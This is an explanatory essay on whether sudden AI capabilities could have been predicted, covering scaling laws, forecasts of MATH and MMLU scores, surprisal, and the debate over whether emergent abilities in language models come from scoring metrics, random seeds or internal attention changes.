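# Explaining surprising AI capabilities afterwards and predicting them beforehand

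## What does it mean to predict, explain or be surprised by an AI capability?

In AI research, a *capability* is something an AI system can do, such as adding three-digit numbers or passing a law exam. Since around 2020, developers of large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, have repeatedly found capabilities in new models that smaller models lacked and few people had expected. Afterwards, someone can usually draw a smooth curve that includes the new capability. The curve's usefulness depends partly on whether anyone could have drawn it before the result was known, and discussions of AI progress are often vague about this. Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, complained that every other paper opens by saying progress has been fast, while few people say how fast or whether anyone predicted it.

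Researchers measure a capability with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, and a *metric*, the rule that turns a system's answers into a score. Two common benchmarks are MATH, a collection of free-response problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The usual metric for both is the share of correct answers. The metric can affect how sudden progress looks. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) compares a model to an athlete in training whose jumps get steadily higher, but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Researchers dispute how many of the sudden improvements in AI are of this kind.

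*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its compute, size or data. The best-established scaling laws concern the model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over many words. The simplest scaling law for loss is a power law, L = a·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are numbers fitted to past models. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

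Here, a *forecast* is a probability distribution over a future outcome that people can check without dispute. "Models will get much better at mathematics" is too vague to count.

### Four claims about one benchmark

Suppose a benchmark called Ledger has 500 bookkeeping problems, each with one correct figure, and the metric is the share of figures that are exactly right. By March, three models have scores. The one trained with 10^22 operations scored 2%, the one with 10^23 scored 4% and the one with 10^24 scored 8%. In November the developer releases a model trained with 10^25 operations, and it scores 61%.

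In March, Ana made a dated forecast by writing down a 5% probability that some model would reach 50% on Ledger by 31 December. The result does not refute her forecast, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. But if events she gives 5% happen much more often than that, her probabilities are bad, and anyone can see this because she recorded them before she knew the outcomes.

Also in March, Ben ran a backtest. He set aside the 8% score, looked only at the two older models, saw that ten times the compute had doubled the score, and used that doubling rule to "predict" 8% for the third model. The prediction was correct, and it could have been wrong, since the withheld score might have been 5% or 20%. But Ben had already seen the 8%, so if doubling had failed, he could have tried other rules until one passed and mentioned only that one. Passing the backtest also doesn't guarantee that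 the rule will work for the next model. Doubling gives 16% for the November model, which is 45 points too low.

In December, when all four scores are public, Chloe fits a cubic curve to them against the logarithm of compute. A cubic has four adjustable coefficients, so it passes exactly through any four such points. It would have fitted just as well if the November model had scored 16% or 90%. Unlike a formula with two adjustable numbers, it could not have missed the past scores. Her curve can be wrong only when she extends it, and for a model with 10^26 operations it gives an impossible score of 210%.

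Dev has no curve. He says the new model had finally learned to carry digits from one column to the next. This may well be true, but his explanation doesn't specify a score or an amount of compute. It would have fit a result of 40% equally well, and if the model had scored 16%, Dev could have said that carrying is hard to learn. He can still test his explanation by working out what it implies about something nobody has looked at yet. If carrying was the obstacle, the older models should have failed mainly on the problems that need it, and their answers are presumably still on file.

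Explanations are still useful. Ana predicted a number but didn't explain where the improvement would come from, and Dev's idea, if it is right, may be more useful to somebody who wants to build the next model. People can also commit to an explanation in advance. In July 2022 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts for MATH and MMLU with reasons, including a list of likely sources of improvement. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reviews the reasons as well as the numbers. Most of the listed sources had contributed, but the list had left out an important one, which was that future models would train on more data as well as being larger.

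### Putting a number on surprise

Call an outcome a surprise for a forecaster if the forecaster had given it a low probability. Information theory has a standard way to say how much of a surprise it was. The *surprisal* of an outcome with prior probability p is

surprisal = −log₂(p),

and its unit is the bit. An outcome given 50% carries 1 bit and one given 25% carries 2, so each halving of the probability adds a bit. At 5% the surprisal is about 4.3 bits and at 1% about 6.6. The November score therefore cost Ana 4.3 bits. Had the year ended without a model reaching 50%, she would have suffered only −log₂(0.95), or 0.07 bits. A colleague who had put the chance at one half would have taken 1 bit either way. (One common rule for scoring forecasts uses the same quantity.)

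Surprisal works well for questions with a few possible answers, but less well for scores, because any exact score is improbable. Ledger has 501 possible results, and even somebody who confidently expected "about 60%" would have put only a few per cent on exactly 305 right answers. The usual remedy is to look at where the result fell in the forecaster's whole distribution. Suppose Ana had spread her probability over all the possible scores, with half of it below 18% and 95% of it below 50%. The actual 61% then lies above her 95th percentile. The same method works for dates, except that faster progress than expected gives a low percentile rather than a high one. If Ana puts a 5% probability on a model first passing 50% before the new year, and one does so in November, that date falls below her 5th percentile.

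Steinhardt forecast the best scores that any system would achieve on MATH and MMLU by 30 June 2023. The MATH result landed at the 41st percentile of the forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was a surprise in the sense used here. Two results are too few to show that a forecaster is well calibrated, which would mean, among other things, that about one outcome in twenty lands above the 95th percentile.

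Astonishment is a feeling, distinct from surprisal, and either can occur without the other. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, the philosophers Baras and Na'aman discuss a couple from Tennessee who won a lottery at odds of 292 million to one, a surprisal of about 28 bits. A stranger who reads about the win has no reason to be astonished, because some couple or other was going to win, but the winners' friends do have a reason. On Baras and Na'aman's account, surprise is fitting when a fact is both unexpected and significant to the person, and the significance can be personal, moral, epistemic or aesthetic.

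*The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise* (Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl, 2017) reviews experiments in which people rate how surprised they feel. The ratings mostly follow unexpectedness. In one study of quiz questions, the average within-person correlation between the two was 0.78. But when people have several outcomes in mind, the feeling also seems to depend on how likely they thought the leading alternative was. One model in the review calculates the intensity of surprise as log₂(1 + P(M) − P(A)), where P(A) is the probability of what happened and P(M) is that of the most likely alternative. For an outcome with a 5% chance, the formula gives 0.93 if a single alternative had the other 95%, but zero if there were twenty outcomes with 5% each, although the surprisal is 4.3 bits in both cases.

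So the public's reaction to a new model is weak evidence of whether forecasts succeeded. For a forecaster, how much the result changes their mind may matter more. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) lists 18 mathematical definitions of surprise, some of which measure the size of the change in belief instead of the improbability of the observation. In the paper's example, a person who sees a street covered in snow after a forecast of sunshine may be surprised because their expectation was wrong, or because the weather forecast now deserves less trust. *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) goes further, arguing that an observation is surprising when it undermines the model that a person was using. Ana's 4.3 bits of surprise are compatible with her deciding that 61% was her one miss in twenty and carrying on as before,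 or with her concluding that the doubling trend was never any guide.

### Whose surprise, on what information, about which question?

To call GPT-4 surprising, we need to specify who was surprised, since surprisal depends on the probability someone assigned to the outcome. Modirshanechi and colleagues build this into their framework by using the probability "in the eye of the agent". In June 2023, the MMLU score landed at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast but fell far outside the distribution of the forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The Hypermind forecasts had closed a month after Steinhardt's, so those forecasters had, if anything, more information.

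How surprising a result is also depends on what the forecaster already knows. One participant in these contests commented under Steinhardt's post that they had sat out the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score months before the public did, so the surprisal for them was close to zero. A survey about FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, provides a cleaner example. The best score stood at 2% until OpenAI's o3 model reached 24% in late 2024. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before they knew of it. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. Whether a later FrontierMath result was a surprise therefore depends on which group is meant.

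An information set is also more than a list of facts, because people do not work out everything that follows from what they know. Baras and Na'aman give the example of the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). If you write each one a decimal place further along than the last, starting from 0.01, they add up to exactly 1/89. This sum was never uncertain in the way a lottery is, but it still surprises most people who meet it. Similarly, the data needed for a good forecast of a new model's score may have been in public tables without anyone having done the calculation.

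Whether a result counts as a surprise also depends on how the forecasting question is worded. In 2021 Steinhardt's group asked Hypermind forecasters to predict the best MATH score as of 30 June 2022. They predicted 12.7%, and the best score was 50.3%. Steinhardt (2022) notes in *AI forecasting one year in* that the paper with the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. Before that, the record was around 7%, so if the paper had appeared one day later, the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. The rules on tools also matter. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH, but that score did not count because the question had assumed no calculator.

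A group of forecasters can also predict one AI trend fairly well and be surprised by another. The AI Futures Project reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that a survey's combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

The classic statement of the problem for language models is *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, an early 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic. In it, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued that large models combine two properties that seem to conflict. Their loss over a broad range of text falls so regularly with compute, data and model size that developers can plan an expensive training run around it, but it is much harder to predict what a model will be able to do on a particular task.

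The examples compare models by their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On three-digit addition, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30%, and the full model with 280 billion scored 60%. In a set of Google models that write programs, the share of programs that solved a given problem rose very little as model size grew about a hundredfold, then went from 6% to 13% when size roughly doubled to 138 billion parameters.

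A model's average performance can change smoothly even when its performance on individual tasks changes abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly with little effect on the average. They offer this as an intuition and say it is not clear when or why the abrupt changes happen.

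In the paper, accuracy on addition stays flat as models grow and then rises abruptly, so extending the flat part of the curve gives the wrong prediction. But the paper does not report what probability anybody had given to 80% accuracy at 175 billion parameters. The same information is missing from much of the later literature on *emergent abilities*, meaning abilities that are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable by extrapolation from the smaller ones. The failure of one simple extrapolation does not establish that the result surprised people, or that the surprise was unavoidable.

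### Unasked, underrated or out of reach

A capability can catch people out in at least three ways, and each of them calls for a different repair.

Some AI capabilities go unpredicted because nobody thought to ask about them. A language model accepts any text as input, so whole areas of competence can go unnoticed until somebody tries them. Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated this with a task that they think no one should give to a language model, predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They gave models of increasing size short descriptions of more than 7,000 defendants from a Florida dataset. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. Like COMPAS, it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Nobody had forecast this ability, so it has no surprisal.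 People do seem to have expectations about things they have never considered. Baras and Na'aman, for example, would be astonished by a pink elephant in their local botanical garden, even though they had never thought about the possibility. But an unspoken expectation leaves no record, and asking people to reconstruct it once they know the answer is a poor substitute for a forecast. It would have helped to ask forecasters about more tasks beforehand.

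In other cases, people did ask about the outcome beforehand and gave it a low probability. The 2022 MATH result is the best-documented example. Steinhardt was not persuaded that the set-up explained the low probabilities, although Hypermind's interface limited how widely forecasters could spread their bets on some questions. His main reason was a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, which had been free to use any distribution it liked. Samotsvety put 50.3%, the score reached in 2022, at around the 75th percentile for 2026. The low probabilities may still have been avoidable. A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks, such as Lambada, where they went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. On that basis, the commenter thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than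 a 5% chance, but admitted to having worked this out after the fact. A low probability also need not be an error, since events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty if the forecaster is well calibrated.

The remaining possibility is that no method available at the time could have done better. It is the most interesting of the three and by far the hardest to establish, because it is a claim about every method, including those nobody tried. Barak gives a reason to think such cases exist. Many real tasks require a long chain of steps to go right, and before any model has solved the task, people may not know what the steps are. Someone could then predict a model's loss exactly without knowing which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot. If so, the remedy is to forecast with wider probability distributions and prepare for several outcomes, because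 better curve-fitting will not help. But Barak argues only that people may not know the steps, so anyone who claims that a particular capability was unpredictable still has to show that people could not have known them.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who study complex systems, discuss that difficulty most fully in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They sort claims of emergence in language models into three types: sharp improvements with scale, abilities that nobody specifically trained for, and internal "world models" that form as a by-product of learning to predict text. They argue that claims of the first two types assume the ability is new and general, doesn't rely on memorised examples or shortcuts, is absent in smaller models, and is unexpected given the training data and the model's size. In their judgement, nobody has conclusively verified any of these assumptions.

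The last assumption is the troublesome one, because language models have enormous numbers of parameters that interact in complicated ways, and they learn from more text than anyone could read. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that pinpointing which of the resulting capabilities is surprising is "incredibly difficult". If the text already contains, in some form, everything needed for arithmetic or legal reasoning, a model that absorbs enough of it should be able to do both, and these abilities are less remarkable than they look. They also do not think that a sudden jump in ability is enough to show emergence. A program missing its final loop does nothing useful and works as soon as a programmer adds the loop, but nobody would call that emergence. They would keep the word for cases where researchers can show that the network has reorganised internally around simpler, higher-level variables.

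Baras and Na'aman distinguish what a person actually expected from what it would have been fitting to expect, which is the difference between "I didn't see it coming" and "how could you not see it coming?" The difficulty that Krakauer and colleagues describe applies only to what is fitting to expect. Judging whether an ability *ought* to surprise a well-informed observer requires knowing what the training data and the model's size imply, and at present nobody can work that out in general. Krakauer and colleagues say there is no theory of which tasks models will master simply by getting larger. We can tell whether an ability *did* surprise a particular forecaster without a theory of neural networks if the forecaster wrote down a probability before the result.

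## Do sudden jumps in ability come from the way models are scored?

Most of the argument about emergent abilities goes back to one survey, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of cases in which a language model could do something that smaller models could not. The definition of emergent abilities given above comes from this survey. In the typical graph, models do no better than guessing until they pass some critical size, and then their scores rise steeply.

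The list includes GPT-3's arithmetic and Gopher's MMLU results, along with other models that show the same pattern. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero on arithmetic until about 10^23 operations of training compute, whereas GPT-3's scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22. On MMLU, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla models also did no better than guessing when trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer, and much better with 3 to 5 × 10^23.

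Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Their explanation was reasonable, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

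The size at which models begin to beat chance also depends on more than the task. BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks. On 14 of them, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion had not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring might have produced these jumps. Their argument starts with *tokens*, the pieces of text (words, parts of words, digits) that a language model writes one at a time. Suppose the loss per token follows a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives p, the probability of the correct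 token:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose an answer is L tokens long and the metric is *exact match*, which gives credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L.

The tokens in a real answer are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. An error in carrying, for example, can spoil more than one digit. But the approximation is good enough to show the shape of the curve. For an answer of ten tokens it gives:

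| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors in a typical answer but adds only 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and adds 55 points.

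A small test set can hide early progress. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right half the time, it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. If the per-token chance is 0.3, the whole answer is right about six times in a million. A family of models could therefore improve from 0.3 to 0.5, multiplying its exact-match accuracy by about 165, and the graph would probably show zero both times. With 10,000 questions, the better model would get about ten right. Schaeffer and colleagues add that developers train few very large models, so the steep part of the curve is often based on one or two points.

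Answers to multiple-choice questions are usually a single letter, so p^L cannot explain the jumps there. A threshold explains them, like the hurdle in Barak's comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains many apparent jumps the same way. On a question with two options, a model goes from no credit to full credit when the probability it gives the right one rises from 49% to 51%. But a whole benchmark can jump this way only if many of its questions cross the threshold at about the same model size.

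We can estimate GPT-3's accuracy per digit by running the p^L formula backwards on its addition scores, which went from under 1% to 8% and then 80%. If we treat each sum as three digits long, the cube roots give under 22%, then 43%, then 93%. This rise is less sudden, but accuracy per digit still more than doubles in the last step. In that step, loss falls 11-fold, however many digits we assume, while model size grows 13-fold. Loss on general text falls far more slowly than that. So the metric can explain why nobody noticed the early progress on addition, but it doesn't explain why the models got better at digits so quickly.

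### The three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their account on arithmetic, using four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers stayed low and then rose sharply as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer, and the improvement looked smooth. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L implies.

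In their survey of the dispute, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) are not convinced that scoring explains the jumps. They point out that if the right answer to a sum is 9724 and a model writes 2724, the edit distance is only one token although the answer is off by 7,000. They also note that the graph with the extra test problems has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. This is a fair objection to the word "smooth", but it doesn't affect the finding about the small models. A more basic problem is that there was no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, and two points can't show how abruptly the curve rises between them.

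Schaeffer and colleagues' second test was a meta-analysis of BIG-Bench. Wei had annotated by hand which combinations of task, metric and model family showed an emergent ability. Over 92% of them used exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, two of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-Bench tasks. An automatic measure of jumpiness also flagged few metrics, at most five of the 39. This measure divides the full range of a model family's scores by the typical change in score between neighbouring model sizes, and Schaeffer and colleagues required a result above 100. Berti and colleagues think that threshold is too strict, since four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5. Their objection does not affect the 92% figure, which comes from the hand annotations, but that figure would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway.

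A more direct check is to rescore the same outputs with a different metric. LaMDA's outputs were public, so Schaeffer and colleagues rescored tasks on which its performance had jumped under multiple-choice accuracy. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a model gave and the correct outcome, and the jumps disappeared. By Berti and colleagues' count, though, this check covered three tasks, one of which had not really jumped under the original metric.

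For the third test, the researchers produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving a network credit only if it classified every image in a group correctly.

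The image experiments prove that a metric alone can produce a jump, but they cannot show that the metric caused the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming language models have no emergent abilities. The two groups also disagreed less than the word "mirage" suggests. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks, found that it improved even in small models whose scores were flat, and concluded that the metric was at best an incomplete explanation.

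### Tasks that still bend under a smoother metric

Replying to the critics in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps vanish under a softer metric but gives examples of others that do not. One occurs when models convert text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the symbols that dictionaries use for pronunciation. The loss on this task has a large kink at the model size where the score starts to rise sharply. Wei also shows that several metrics with partial credit rise sharply at the same size as exact match.

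The kink in the loss is better evidence. A metric can give partial credit and still be steep, as Schaeffer and colleagues had found with ROUGE-L-Sum, one of the metrics BIG-Bench uses. In their simulations, it fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. The loss has no threshold and doesn't require a whole answer to be right, so neither of their mechanisms accounts for a kink in it.

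Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found more cases of this kind in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested copies saved throughout training. On MMLU and three other benchmarks, all three models scored no better than guessing until their loss on general text had fallen to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. The threshold was still there when the researchers measured the probability of the correct option, or the Brier score. (The Brier score had also been falling before the threshold, but a model that is guessing can lower it just by guessing less confidently.) Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, which suggests that loss is a better variable than size to plot scores against.

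Berti and colleagues describe further results on both sides of this question. Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and found that the models' knowledge of the biographies changed abruptly with both model size and the share of biographies in the mix, even when measured by loss. But Sun and Wang analysed the scores of more than 5,700 public leaderboard models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. The two findings may be compatible, because the leaderboard models differ in their data and training methods. If each kind of model improved suddenly at a different size, the combined curve would be gradual.

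Wei's other counterexample is tasks on which performance gets worse and then better as models grow. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse, and eleven entries won. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave those tasks to PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times the compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores kept falling on only four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

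A metric cannot produce this pattern by itself. If a model gets better at every question, p^L rises, and so does any other score that rewards better answers. A dip therefore means that the larger model did worse on some questions. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain a distractor. In one of the prize tasks, the model has to treat "998+109" as text and give its first digit, which is 9. A small model guesses. A somewhat larger one may do the addition, get 1107 and answer 1. An even larger one might follow the instruction, although PaLM had not reached that point on this task. The researchers call the idea speculative and did not test it.

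The recoveries were often modest. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the report on the prize, notes that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of the U-shaped tasks. It also describes a task with the opposite pattern, where models first improved with size and then got worse.

### Same size, different luck

Developers tend to train only one model of each size, which weakens most graphs of ability against size. Neither camp had dealt with this problem. A number called the *seed* determines the random parameter values a model starts from and the random order in which it goes through the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds.

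In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 models fell into two groups, with some having learned a method that worked for longer numbers and the others mostly failing. As models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average score of those that succeeded.

A made-up example shows how this can look like a sudden jump. Suppose the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, and that a successful model scores 90% and a failed one 5%. The average score rises from 14% to 31%, 56% and 82%. But if you train one model of each size, the most likely series of scores is 5%, 5%, 90%, 90%. With other seeds, the jump could come one size earlier or later, or the score could rise, fall and rise again.

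Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change across sizes. Networks with fewer than three layers never succeeded at the longer additions, but some with three layers did very well. The ability therefore requires a minimum size, but a typical model acquires it only at a larger size, so a researcher who trained one model per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which has no threshold, so exact match does not explain them. They then ran a similar experiment on real language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset part of the last layers to random values and continued training with 80 different seeds on news text plus some MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the smaller models split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above, while the larger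 ones all did about as well as guessing or better. This split also persisted under a continuous metric. A score near 0% on a test with four options means that the model is not producing valid answers, so much of this split comes from learning the format of the test, and it is weaker evidence of sudden gains in knowledge or reasoning.

Random variation can also produce a U-shaped curve. On a counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider because the chance of success dipped, even though average accuracy among the successful models rose throughout. This is an alternative to the distractor explanation, but nobody has retrained PaLM dozens of times to find out which is right for the prize tasks.

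### Learning where to look

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of public language models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting 9 after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot with the seed. In the run that the researchers plot, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next, with no scoring threshold involved, because probability is a continuous metric.

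The leap coincided with a change in the model's *attention heads*, which determine, for each token, how much information to take from each of the earlier ones. Before the leap, the relevant heads spread their attention roughly evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and another on the token to be copied. To test whether this change caused the leap, the researchers took the copy of the model saved just before it and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the copy saved just after, changing nothing else. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could. The researchers got similar results on three other simple tasks.

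Baherwani and colleagues also trained small networks on strings of 16 random bits, where each output bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly. They traced one of these drops to the point when two attention heads began attending to the right input bits for one position. When the researchers nudged the network's attention towards the right bits, it learned the task almost immediately. With 32 bits, the networks mostly failed to learn at all within 10,000 training steps.

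If you know two of the three relevant bits in this task, you still have only an even chance of guessing whether the total is odd. A network that has found most of the pattern therefore does no better than chance, even if the scoring allows partial credit. The problem itself is all-or-nothing, whereas in the p^L argument the all-or-nothing result comes from the researcher's decision to give no partial credit. Many real abilities presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

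The Pythia models all have fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks are elementary, so it is unclear whether reasoning or programming skills appear in the same way. These jumps also happen during training, while the original dispute was about model size, but the results on seeds help connect the two. If each model's ability jumps at a random point in training, and tends to jump earlier in larger models, then more of the larger models will have made the jump by the time training stops. The average over many seeds then rises gradually with size, even though the ability of each model jumps. This fits Ganguli and colleagues' intuition about why overall loss falls smoothly while performance on single tasks jumps.

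### Sharpness and unpredictability

Scoring probably accounts for many of the jumps on the 2022 list, especially on tasks with long answers, exact-match scoring and few test questions, but it doesn't account for all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, comes to the same conclusion, citing sharp transitions seen in continuous metrics and inside networks during single training runs. No one knows how many of the jumps scoring explains. Berti and colleagues say that researchers have looked for an internal mechanism behind only a handful of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue.

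The critical model size that Wei and colleagues described now looks more like a rising probability of success, or a level of loss that models of several sizes can reach. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that scores that stay at zero can hide steady progress, and anyone who claims a jump today should check a continuous metric first. But they assumed that performance per token improves smoothly, which isn't true for some tasks.

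None of this settles whether the abilities were predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues list sharpness and unpredictability as separate properties of emergent abilities, and either can occur without the other. Water freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. Similarly, the p^L curve is steep, but anyone who knew the next model's accuracy per token could calculate its exact-match score. Conversely, the curve for a U-shaped task can be smooth, but a forecaster who has seen only the falling half will wrongly predict that scores will keep falling. When results depend on the random seed, the outcome of a single training run may be unpredictable even if the success rate over many runs is easy to forecast.

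Wei gives a similar answer to the objection that any jump would look smooth with enough models of intermediate sizes. Someone who extends the flat part of the curve will still miss the rise, even if the objection is right. Wei also says that a smoother metric would be "very significant" if it let people predict exact-match scores in advance, but when writing the post, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it did.

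## If a better metric would have shown a capability coming, was it still a surprise?

People who find a smooth curve behind a sudden capability often conclude that the capability should not have surprised anyone. They assume that progress on some metric was smooth, that people could have extended its curve before the new model came out, and that the capability followed from the value the curve would reach.

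People can give a low probability to something that a better calculation would have predicted, so they could have been surprised even if all three premises are true. At most, the premises show that the capability was foreseeable, and people use "foreseeable" for claims of very different strength.

The 61% score on Ledger, the invented bookkeeping benchmark, was *foreseen* if someone recorded a high probability for a score near that before November. It was *foreseeable with what people had* if a careful person would have predicted it from the public data and known methods, whether or not anyone did. It was *foreseeable only in principle* if the forecast needed information that nobody had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, gave an extreme example of the last kind in 2021, when he wrote that people could have said where on the smooth trend lines the important changes would come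 if they had already watched AI develop on a few other planets.

### Finding a smooth metric afterwards

If the metric only has to exist, the first premise is nearly always true, because anyone can turn a series of rising numbers into an index that rises steadily. For Ledger, we could define a "bookkeeping index" that equals 1 at a score of 2%, 2 at 4%, 3 at 8% and 4 at 61%. The index rises by exactly 1 with each tenfold increase in compute, and the next model will presumably reach 5. But the index only relabels the four scores, so nobody can say what score a 5 stands for.

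Readers of LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI risk, argued about whether edit distance and the Brier score, the metrics that made some jumps disappear, are just indexes of this kind. The argument followed Matthew Barnett's post there about the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues on 2 May 2023. Barnett presented the result as good news, on the grounds that people who can predict abilities can also predict when dangerous ones will arrive.

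One commenter objected that researchers had chosen accuracy before they knew how it would behave as models grew, and that nobody had designed the BIG-Bench tasks to show jumps. The smoother metrics came afterwards, and different tasks needed different ones. The commenter accepted that people can always choose a transformation that removes a jump after seeing it, but asked which one they should choose beforehand.

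Another commenter replied that partial credit for a nearly right answer is an obvious idea even to someone who has never heard of emergence. Researchers may have overlooked it because schools seldom mark that way, but schools have their own reasons: it takes time to award, and teachers can't see what probability a pupil gave to each option. The commenter granted the metrics chosen first only a weak preference. They also predicted that if researchers keep using edit distance and the Brier score, most benchmarks will go on showing progress without sudden jumps on those measures. That would count against the charge of fitting curves after the fact.

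The reply is right that these metrics differ from the bookkeeping index. Edit distance and the Brier score are decades older than large language models, and neither has a coefficient that a researcher can adjust until the curve looks straight. So they can fail to smooth the jumps, and sometimes they do. Du and colleagues, for example, still saw a threshold on MMLU when they used the Brier score. But the first commenter is right that researchers who know the results can still pick the smoothest-looking metric from a long list of respectable ones.

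The prediction was also weaker than it sounds. It left "most benchmarks" and "sudden" undefined, and it concerned only the shape of the new curves. Someone could correctly predict that edit distance will improve smoothly without knowing when exact-match accuracy will rise above zero. About two and a half years after the paper came out, a participant in the thread asked what people had successfully predicted with the new metrics since, which is a better test than whether the curves are smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored outputs that models had already produced, which can show that a jump depends on the metric but not that anybody could have forecast it.

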